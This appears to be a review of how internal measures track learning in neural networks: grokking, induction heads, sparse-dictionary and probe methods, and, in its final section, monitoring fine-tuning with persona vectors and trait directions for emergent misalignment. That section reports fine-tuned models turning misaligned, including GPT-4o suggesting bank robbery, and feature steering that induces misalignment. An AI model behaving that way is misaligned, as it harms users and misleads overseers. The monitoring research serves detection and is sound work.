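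In two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the highest persistence of any loop stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalised. Networks without attention showed a larger rise. Tang and colleagues also shuffled some of the training labels to see what happens when networks fail to generalise. With up to 10% of the labels shuffled, the transformers still grokked and the loop formed. With 20% or more, they didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, and persistence was no longer correlated with test accuracy.

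However, the loop gives no early warning. In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the topology did, and in the networks without attention, both changed at about the same time. Persistence therefore fails the timing condition for a progress measure, although it confirms that a particular structure has formed.

For one run, Tang and colleagues also computed restricted and excluded accuracy, which closely followed ordinary test accuracy. This comparison is little help in judging the 2023 measures, because they are losses and can change while accuracy stays flat. But it shows that the Fourier and topological analyses place the structure's formation at roughly the same point in training.

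On MNIST, persistence rose slowly and no single loop stood out. There is no reason to expect handwritten digits to lie on one circle. Someone can use this measure without knowing the algorithm, but they need some idea of the shape the solution will take.

### Networks that stop generalising

All these measures were designed to detect improvement, so a network that generalises and then gets worse is a hard case for them. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued training two networks long after they had grokked. One was a transformer with the same dimensions as the one Nanda and colleagues studied, also trained on addition modulo 113. In the run they examined most closely, its test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to 60%, while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happened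 without any change to the training data. An accuracy of 60% is still far above chance, which is below 1% with 113 possible answers, although they describe the fall as a collapse to chance.

The other network learned from 1,000 MNIST images without weight decay and also lost much of its test accuracy, after about a million steps. Prakash and Martin computed several older measures for it, including activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are nearly inactive. Sparsity rose as the network improved and kept rising as the network got worse, so nobody could tell from sparsity alone which was happening. The size of the weights didn't clearly identify the decline either.

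Their own signal is a count of what they call correlation traps. They randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix multiplied by its transpose. Random matrix theory predicts the range of these eigenvalues. An eigenvalue far above that range is a trap, and typically means that a few weights have become extremely large. In the modular addition network, none of the eight weight matrices had a trap before or during successful generalisation, but each had between three and seven after accuracy fell.

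Counting the traps requires only the weights, not data. But the traps appeared at about the time accuracy fell, so counting them detects the decline but hardly predicts it. They also appeared in the MNIST network when it had weight decay and lost very little accuracy, so a few traps don't necessarily mean a serious problem. Martin developed WeightWatcher, the software that counts the traps, so an independent test would make the result more convincing.

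The modular addition run also shows a weakness in the original progress measures. The network's main frequencies stayed at 49, 16 and 6 throughout, but their share of the embedding was 28% before grokking, 89% at the peak and 12% after the decline. Yet in the logits, the corresponding waves were 7 to 16 times as large after the decline as at the peak. Restricted loss keeps only these waves, so it would probably have stayed low while the network got 40% of its test questions wrong. A researcher could notice this by comparing restricted loss with test loss, or by tracking the Gini coefficient of the embedding, which should have fallen.

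### Forecasts from the size of the weights

The second problem is to predict the jump. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, base their forecast on *V*, the sum of squared weights. They assume that *V* shrinks at a steady rate after memorisation and that the network generalises when it falls to a threshold *V*\*. The delay is then approximately

ln(*V*ₘ / *V*\*) / (2κηλ),

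where *V*ₘ is the value of *V* when the network has memorised its training data, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With weight decay alone, κ would be 1. In AdamW runs, the updates that fit the training data work against the shrinkage, and κ is about 0.25.

If *V*ₘ is 11,900, *V*\* is 2,500, the learning rate is 0.001 and the weight decay is 1, the formula predicts a delay of about 3,100 steps. A researcher could make this prediction as soon as the network has memorised the training data, far earlier than with any other measure in this section.

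Truong and colleagues estimated κ and *V*\* from runs with one group of settings, then held them fixed. For 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, the predicted delays were off by 17.7% on average, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Repeated runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so there was little room for improvement. The average error rose to 23.3% across a total of 46 runs that included other types of network and other moduli, and it was 67% at modulus 53.

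This is a proper test in that they fixed the threshold beforehand. It is less clear how much of the success comes from measuring the weights. The formula also contains the learning rate and the weight decay, which a researcher knows before training starts and which account for much of the range in delays. Truong and colleagues found that the ratio of *V*\* to *V*ₘ varied fairly little among one-layer transformers. If the ratio were constant, the logarithm would be too, and a researcher could forecast the delay by dividing a fixed number by ηλ, without looking inside the network.

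The formula also leaves out the amount of training data. It would predict a grokking time even for the networks that only memorised 10% of the addition table, and it would be badly wrong about the 18-million-epoch run of Varma and colleagues, whose training set was close to the critical size.

Truong and colleagues accept that shrinking weights are not enough. They found that the weights also have to turn far enough from their direction at memorisation, by about 47° in their main setting. To test both conditions, they either froze the size of the weights or removed weight decay once the network had memorised. None of the six modified runs grokked, and their weights turned by only about 12°. All three unmodified runs grokked. The angle helps to distinguish stuck networks from those still learning, but it gives much less notice than the formula because an observer has to wait for it to grow.

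These interventions are evidence that weight decay matters in this setting, but they don't show that grokking always requires it. Prieto and colleagues saw networks grok while their weights grew, and the formula gives no usable forecast for such networks.

### Forecasts from spectral entropy

The same researchers tried a different signal in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026). They pass 512 training inputs through a transformer, record the 128 features just before the output layer, and calculate how the variance is distributed among the main directions in which the features vary. If *q*ₖ is the share of the variance in direction *k*, the normalised spectral entropy is

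*H* = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ / ln 128.

*H* is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all 128 directions and 0 if one direction contains all of it. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, *H* fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at the jump, which is equivalent to going from an even spread over 44 directions to one over 19.

The entropy is easier to interpret than the size of the weights. In five further runs, it fell as the features became more like waves in *a* + *b*, with an average correlation of −0.82 before the jump. It therefore seems to track the Fourier structure as it forms, and measuring it doesn't require looking for waves.

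In ten runs by Truong and colleagues, *H* averaged 0.609 at the moment of the jump and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. They report that *H* falls below 0.609 before every jump, on average 1,020 steps ahead. Their figures don't support this, because runs that jumped at a higher value had not yet crossed the threshold. The 1,020-step lead is for a different event, a fall in *H* of more than 0.05 within five successive checks. That fall came before the jump in all ten of these runs, but in only five of ten runs on permutations.

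They forecast the number of steps left as 245,000 × (*H* − 0.609)^1.65, which gives about 4,700 steps at *H* = 0.70. They report an average error of 4.1%, or 3.2% when they predict each run from the other nine. The 3.2% is measured one step before the jump, when the trivial forecast "at the next step" would be exactly right. For a run of average length (14,360 steps), it is about 460 steps. Their estimate for forecasts in general is much less precise, with 95% expected to be within about 6,000 steps.

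They also claim an average warning of roughly 12,000 steps, counted from the first time the forecast comes within 20% of the true date. No one could recognise that moment without already knowing the true date. Always guessing the average date of earlier runs would also pass this test, from the first step, on any run whose true date is close to that average.

In these runs, entropy's distance from the threshold explained 51% of the variance in the remaining time, compared with 7% for the size of the weights. The comparison covered seven predictors but left out the number of steps already taken, which is an obvious alternative when all ten runs have the same settings.

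The two papers also conflict on how the size of the weights changes, though both used one-layer transformers, AdamW and addition modulo 97. In the entropy experiments the weights grew and then levelled off, while the first-passage formula relies on them shrinking throughout the delay. If the weights level off before the jump, the formula cannot predict when the jump will come.

To test whether the fall in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues mixed each input's features with 10% of another input's at every training step. This kept the entropy higher and delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps on average. When they also forced the size of the weights to follow its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and two of 30 runs never generalised. These results are direct evidence that disturbing the features delays generalisation, but the mixing also makes every training question harder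 to answer, which could slow learning for reasons unrelated to entropy.

Low entropy can also wrongly predict grokking. Entropy fell in networks without attention that never grokked, and their features barely resembled waves. The right threshold varies between tasks, from 0.589 for multiplication and subtraction modulo 97 to 0.655 for permutations. Someone training a network on a new task would need some completed runs before knowing which value to watch for.

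### Comparison with a held-out set

A small held-out set is enough to detect the jump in accuracy, whatever algorithm the network learns. A hundred unseen pairs, less than 1% of the addition table modulo 113, would measure an accuracy of 50% to within about ten percentage points, and the jump is from nearly zero to nearly 100%. To improve on this, a general measure has to give earlier notice, work without held-out answers, or reveal something about the cause.

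| Measure | What it requires | Timing relative to test accuracy | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main embedding difference | embeddings of ordered inputs | moves with test loss | networks with more layers |
| Refitted output layer | held-out answers | 3,100 to 5,200 updates earlier in 20 runs | transformers, where it comes later |
| Longest-lasting loop | embeddings | same time or later | tasks without a circular structure |
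| Correlation traps | weights | appear around the decline | networks with traps but little decline |
| First-passage formula | weights, settings and earlier runs | forecast at memorisation | too little data, or growing weights |
| Spectral entropy | training inputs and earlier runs | sharp fall about 1,000 steps earlier | networks without attention |

With the same held-out pairs, refitting the output layer reveals more than measuring the network's own accuracy. In the 20 runs with one hidden layer, it would have shown thousands of updates earlier that the network was on its way to generalising. It is the best of these measures when it works, but the transformer results mean that a low refit accuracy is not evidence against hidden progress.

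The refit shows whether useful information has reached the features, but not which rule the network will use. Spectral entropy is less direct evidence, because it shows only that the features have become concentrated in fewer directions, which can happen without the network learning a general rule. Restricted loss applies to far fewer networks, but when it falls, a researcher knows which computation is responsible and can remove it to check. The closest equivalents for the general measures are coarse interventions, such as mixing features or freezing the size of all the weights, which affect much more than one circuit.

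The forecasts also don't address the most important decision during a long plateau, whether to keep training. The first-passage formula and the entropy forecast both assume that a network will generalise and estimate only when. According to Truong and colleagues, Notsawo and colleagues used oscillations early in training in 2023 to predict whether a network would grok, but not how long it would take. A useful test of both questions would include runs with too little data to generalise, fix every threshold in advance, and compare each forecast with one based only on the training settings and the number of steps so far.

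## Internal changes that precede new abilities in pretraining

Language models acquire many of their abilities in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues describe three ways in which progress measures might carry over from small networks to these models, depending on how far mechanistic interpretability succeeds:

- If researchers can work out complete mechanisms in large models, they can repeat the modular addition analysis and use parts of each mechanism as progress measures. Nanda and colleagues consider it unclear whether this will be possible, or whether everything these models do even has an explanation that people could understand.
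- If researchers can fully understand only small models, they can use that knowledge to recognise fragments of the same mechanisms in larger ones. Nanda and colleagues find this relatively plausible.
- If large models remain opaque, automated tools might still produce useful measures that nobody can interpret. Researchers might also find measures that work for any task, after testing them on small networks they already understand.

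"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" gives research on induction heads as its example of working from fragments. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the same text.

### Induction heads

Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model reaches "Durs" again. Two attention heads in different layers combine to predict "leys". The first, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of the earlier "leys" records that "Durs" came just before. The second, called an induction head, matches the current "Durs" with that information, attends to the earlier "leys" and raises the logit for "leys". This mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

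In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked the formation of induction heads in 34 transformers to find out whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better by using what came earlier in it. Their in-context learning score is the difference between a model's average loss on the 500th token of a passage and its average loss on the 50th. The difference is larger when the model gains more from the extra context.

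In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically puts about 1.5 times as much probability on the right token late in a passage as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was perhaps the first 1% to 2% of training. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

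On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models that Olsson and colleagues tested became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs". An induction head would be expected to make this mistake, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

The induction heads appeared at the same time as the ability, so they gave no early warning. The team had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models and could have missed heads that formed slightly earlier. At least at this resolution, the strength of the induction heads doesn't meet Nanda and colleagues' condition that a progress measure must change before the ability appears.

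The evidence for a causal link is better. How much attention an earlier position receives depends on how well its key, a list of numbers computed there, matches a query computed at the current position. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, and in an ordinary transformer an earlier layer has to supply it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

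new key at *j* = *s* · (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) · (key at *j* − 1),

where training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With these "smeared keys", a single layer can do the work of both heads. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier.

This experiment changes how easily the circuit can form and shows that the ability shifts with it, which ablating a finished network cannot show. But smeared keys may also help with other computations that depend on neighbouring tokens. Removing induction heads from small models without neuron layers eliminated almost all in-context learning, which supports the same conclusion. The team had no ablations for their largest models, and they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as correlational. Perhaps the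 models learned at this point to combine information across layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Nanda and colleagues conjectured that circuits form at an increasing rate because their parts are useful only together. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by supplying some parts of an induction circuit from the start of training and observing how the rest developed.

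In one experiment, two-layer transformers received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third character that matched one of the first two. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the networks had to find the answer in the sequence itself. They soon learned to choose between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

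A simplified version of the team's toy model shows how parts that depend on each other can produce such a jump. Three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* each start at 0.1, and training minimises ½(1 − *abc*)², which is smallest when their product is 1. The push on *a* is (1 − *abc*)*bc*, which is very small while *b* and *c* are small. The table compares training all three numbers with training only *a* while *b* and *c* are fixed at 1.

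| Time | Product when all three learn | Product when only *a* learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.11 | above 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.42 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |

When all three numbers are trained together, most of the progress comes in the last fifth of the time shown. When only *a* still has to be learned, it improves fastest at the start, and there is no late jump.

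Singh and colleagues did the equivalent in their transformers by clamping activations (holding them at chosen values) throughout training. When the network had to learn only to copy the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start. It also fell fairly smoothly when the network had to learn only to match the third character with an earlier one. When they supplied only the first layer's contribution, a jump remained, but it lasted about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. They conclude that the jump comes from the interaction between copying information from the previous token, matching, and copying the label.

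Networks also learn several induction heads, whose contributions add up. When the strongest head was removed, the others still reached about 98% accuracy, as did the strongest head alone. Barez and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of many gradual contributions adding up to a sharp change. But networks trained with only one working head in the second layer also improved suddenly, so adding up the heads' contributions can't explain the sharp change.

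Clamping also helped explain why the timing of the jump changed. With more kinds of character, the jump came later because matching took longer to learn, while copying was unaffected. With more labels, copying took longer instead. The network learns each part much faster by itself than it learns the whole circuit. A researcher might therefore be able to estimate how a change in the data would affect the timing without training a full network each time, but this requires knowing the circuit well enough to supply its missing parts.

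In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a more precise rule for a minimal task and a modified transformer. The time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the head's emergence. This is a rare case in which researchers can predict how a circuit's timing will change, though they predict it from the task's settings, not from measurements taken during training.

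### Grammar and factual recall

Other mechanisms form before the ability they support. Barez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2024) found an example in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. Some attention heads in these models learn to follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject. This syntactic attention emerged during a sharp drop in training loss, and scores on a grammar benchmark improved only afterwards.

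The internal structure therefore appeared before the benchmark result, but not before the loss changed. Someone watching the loss would have noticed that something had happened, but not known what it was.

Chen and colleagues also suppressed syntactic attention during training, and the grammatical ability appeared later. Singh and colleagues describe this line of work as mainly adding a penalty to the loss. The delay is direct evidence that syntactic attention contributes to the ability, but the reservation about the arithmetic experiments applies here too, since a penalty on attention patterns may also hinder other learning.

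The closest parallel to the modular addition network comes from research on how models learn facts. Zucchet and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues summarise, found that performance on factual knowledge plateaus for an extended period, then improves rapidly. Attention-based circuits for recalling facts form during the plateau, which depends on how often different people or things appear in the training data. As in grokking, a circuit develops while the score is flat. This order of events rules out the possibility that the circuit appears only after the model has improved, but it doesn't establish that the circuit causes the improvement.

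### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Induction heads are easy to track because researchers know what they do. For most other mechanisms, researchers first have to find something to track, often with a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a single direction in the activations and might, for example, be active on plural nouns.

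Dictionaries fitted to different checkpoints are hard to compare because feature 17 in one need not correspond to feature 17 in another. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints together. It approximates the activations at checkpoint *c* as

**b**_c + Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ,_c,

where *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on a piece of text, **d**ᵢ,_c is the feature's direction at that checkpoint, and **b**_c is a constant. The strength is the same for every checkpoint, but the direction can change or shrink to nothing. If **d**ᵢ,_c is close to zero at an early checkpoint and large at a later one, the feature has probably emerged in between.

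Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how three language models with about a billion weights each learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. In one of them, Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance (50%) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. They fitted dictionaries of 16,384 features to activations from the model's middle layer. They then estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, and calculated what share of the feature's total effect came from each checkpoint.

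After 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to particular words or fragments, such as "woman" or the ending "-ans". By 4 billion, there were broader ones, such as a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. Others became important later. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had almost none of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 18% at 4 billion and 82% at 286 billion, although accuracy hardly changed between the last two points.

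This continued change makes it harder to treat internal changes as a warning of new abilities. In OLMo-1B, another of the models, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations kept changing until 3 trillion. An observer who saw new features forming at that stage might wrongly expect agreement to improve. The features could be a step towards some other ability, or the model could be replacing one way of doing the same task with another.

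Bayazit and colleagues chose which checkpoints to compare by looking for jumps in accuracy and shifts in activations, so their method describes what changed across a known transition. Three checkpoints are too few to establish whether the features or the accuracy changed first. They estimated most effects from gradients rather than by removing each feature, and people labelled the features by reading examples, which involves some judgement.

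### When the output layer lags behind

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found internal changes that more clearly preceded new abilities by separating what a language model's activations contain from how its output layer uses them. The output layer has one row of weights for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row and the model's final activations. A model's activations can therefore contain the right information while the model still gives the wrong answer, if its output rows do not yet point in the right direction.

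They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the final activations as input, to determine whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was nearly perfect by step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, but the model's own choice between verb forms was still no better than chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or only random numbers, also stayed near chance, so the information must have come from the model's processing of the prompt.

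He and colleagues then examined how the output layer develops. They fitted one dictionary to its weights at 32 checkpoints, which requires only the saved weights and no text. In three Pythia models, the output layer reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. Around the same time, its rows began to group words by meaning, for example separating animals from other nouns.

Researchers trained small models with 31 million weights and changed only the output layer's learning rate to test whether how fast that layer learns matters.

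| Learning rate of the output layer | Typical step at which its features peaked |
|---|---|
| a quarter of normal | 128 |
| normal | 64 |
| four times normal | 32 |

The early gap between a probe and the model's own answers was larger in models whose output layer learned more slowly. In these runs the probe predicted how common the next token was, not whether a subject was plural. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the two higher learning rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. Final losses differed by at most 0.06, so the learning rate mainly affected when the models could use the information. The team ran each setting only once, and the output layer holds a much larger share of the weights in these small models than in Pythia-1B.

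The point in training at which an ability appears in a model's answers can therefore depend partly on how fast the output layer learns. This matters most for the earliest abilities, including induction heads, whose formation overlaps with the output layer's reorganisation or soon follows it.

A probe can give earlier warning of a new ability than the model's answers do, as a refitted output layer did in some arithmetic networks. Both show that information is available, but not that the model will come to use it. A probe also requires labelled examples of the ability, so researchers can't use one to find abilities that nobody has thought of.

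### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient might work as a progress measure on any task. It describes how precisely a model's weights have to be set to keep its loss low. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings with loss at most ε above the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient.

For a network with two weights *u* and *v* and the loss *u*² + *v*², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *u*² alone, *v* can take any value, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Real networks have many such flat directions. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. A lower coefficient means more freedom to change the weights, and in this sense a simpler solution.

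Nobody can measure this volume directly in a model with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the coefficient by randomly shifting the weights near their current values and recording how much the loss increases. The coefficient's definition assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints are saved while the loss is still falling, so their estimates are harder to interpret.

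Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout transformer training. According to Barez and colleagues, its trajectory changed when identifiable events occurred, including stages in which attention heads took on specialised roles. Researchers can therefore use the coefficient to divide a training run into stages without specifying what the model should be learning.

Wang and colleagues computed it separately for each attention head in a two-layer transformer, as the same survey describes. Heads with similar functions had similar curves, and the analysis revealed a previously undocumented circuit that memorises common groups of tokens, including groups with other tokens in between. A score designed to detect induction heads would have missed this circuit. The calculation takes a lot of compute, and researchers have applied this refined version only to toy models.

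Because the coefficient is general, a change in its curve shows that the structure of the solution has changed but not which ability is involved. Researchers still have to match each change with an event they have identified by other means. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

### Sudden learning inside a smooth loss

A smooth average loss can hide many separate jumps. If a model learned 100 skills at evenly spaced moments, and each one suddenly lowered the average loss by 0.01, the loss curve would look almost straight. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition, one digit's sudden improvement was not visible in the average loss.

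Plotting the loss for each token separately helps only if each token depends on a single skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide the loss further, by direction in the space of weights. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

1. At a series of checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and collect them into one list of perpendicular directions.
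2. For each token and each direction, estimate how much the model's movement along that direction changed the token's loss. The main term is the slope of the token's loss along the direction multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it. A second term corrects for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training to get one curve for each token and direction, then group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

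The team first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. They ran the method without labels for these digits, then checked whether any group consisted mainly of them.

| Curves used to group tokens | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a jump after the loss levels off |
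|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss separated the digits by position but did not isolate carrying. The 97% figure makes POLCA look somewhat better than it is, because POLCA forms groups separately for every direction and so has more chances to produce a nearly pure group. But carries made up 90% of a group in one of the top two directions, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

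In a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of tokens such as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause, and noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The groups' loss curves along particular directions changed suddenly while the ordinary loss for the same tokens changed smoothly.

These jumps may not be new abilities, because a sudden gain along one direction can coincide with a loss along another, leaving the model's predictions almost unchanged. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discard directions along which the average loss rises over the whole run, then discard tokens whose own loss rises along the remaining directions. In the arithmetic experiment, the second step removed almost half the tokens for a typical direction. These choices require the complete run, so POLCA in this form is a way to find past events worth investigating. It also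 needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment) and a computationally demanding calculation of curvature. Both requirements are obstacles for large models.

### From grokking to pretraining

Pretraining rarely repeats its data many times, and the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on fresh examples improved suddenly but did not grok. The paper's restricted loss, measured with only a known circuit kept, still makes sense for a model that has memorised little. A rise in excluded loss is harder to interpret, because such a model may never have switched from memorised answers to a general rule.

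Grokking experiments and large-scale pretraining also differ in weight decay and dataset size. Barez and colleagues conclude that studies have not shown that the quantitative results from grokking transfer directly to large-scale pretraining. For instance, a formula that predicts the delay from weight decay has no established use in pretraining. The evidence for transfer concerns the more general pattern that internal structure can form before the behaviour it supports.

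Language models also change how they carry out a task. A survey by Barez and colleagues reports a 2024 finding by Tigges and colleagues that different components can take over an algorithm while the algorithm persists. The survey also describes induction heads that later turn into a different type of head, which becomes more important for learning from examples in a prompt. A measure built from the finished model could miss components that carried out the task earlier, just as restricted loss misses a frequency that a network used and then dropped. The timing of new abilities is more stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in their random seeds and found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially.

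Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, which is its main weakness, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers usually start from an ability that did appear, so they examine few cases in which no new ability followed a similar internal change, and can't say how often such a change would have been a false warning.

Forecasts have mostly relied on models' behaviour. Biderman et al. proposed predicting which training sequences a large model will memorise by testing smaller models and early checkpoints of the large one. Snell et al. fine-tuned small models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Internal measures would have to improve on these forecasts to be worth using. He et al. suggest testing whether probes and borrowed output layers can do so, including for abilities that matter for safety.

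## Monitoring fine-tuning through internal representations

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to make it follow instructions or adapt it to a particular job. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards some of them. At this stage, developers worry more about unwanted traits that their tests might miss, such as flattery or cheating, than about abilities that appear late in training.

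To monitor a trait such as flattery during fine-tuning, researchers compare a model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it doesn't, then track how the activations move along that difference. They can't watch an algorithm for flattery form, the way Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, because nobody has reverse-engineered one.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Barez and colleagues give sycophancy, malice and a tendency to hallucinate (make things up) as examples. The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language:

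1. Turn the description into two sets of instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that brings out its opposite.
2. Run the model with both sets and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the persona vector as this difference.
4. During fine-tuning, measure how far the model's average activation has moved along the vector.

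For example, suppose a model had only two activation values, averaging (5, 3) with the trait and (2, −1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average activation from (1, 2) to (2, 3), the projection onto this direction rises from 2.2 to 3.6. If the average moves to (5, −1) instead, the activations change much more but the projection stays at 2.2.

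Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the relevant vector. Researchers can also project the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning to flag datasets and individual examples that would induce the trait.

Developers can also use the vector for preventative steering, which means adding it to the activations during training to limit how much of the trait the model acquires. Adding the vector makes the model show the trait more, but if the vector already supplies the shift that fits the training data, training builds less of that shift into the weights.

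A direction derived before fine-tuning is useful only if it still represents the same thing afterwards. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this by deriving directions for three concepts separately from a base model and from two versions trained with reinforcement learning, one of which could cheat. The trained versions' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the base model's, where 1 means identical. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining still steered the model after post-training. A researcher can therefore choose a direction before a run starts, whereas the key frequencies in modular addition came from the finished network.

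### Features behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on insecure code. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, then suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

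In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

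They call the most effective one the toxic persona feature, because it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal.

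Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature can therefore give warning when the proportion of bad data is still too low to produce measured misalignment. However, the comparison is between separate, fully trained models, so it doesn't establish that the feature rises before misbehaviour within a single run.

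The researchers also chose the feature using models they knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this hindsight by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions.

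### Tracking seven traits across checkpoints

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well such directions work from one checkpoint to the next. They derived directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they combined five instructions encouraging it and five discouraging it with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 activations for each set of instructions.

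They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights using LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A statistical model used these seven numbers to estimate the share of misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the true share was above 6%.

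They calibrated the monitors on four datasets and tested them on three others, with 217 dangerous checkpoints and 251 safe ones:

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 4 | 5 |
| One persona vector, for evil | 8 | 64 |
| Overall size of the activation shift | 52 | 5 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

Part of the seven directions' advantage over the persona vector comes from the statistical model. The persona vector's result came from a linear method. With the same kind of method, the seven directions missed 36 dangerous checkpoints and raised 53 false alarms.

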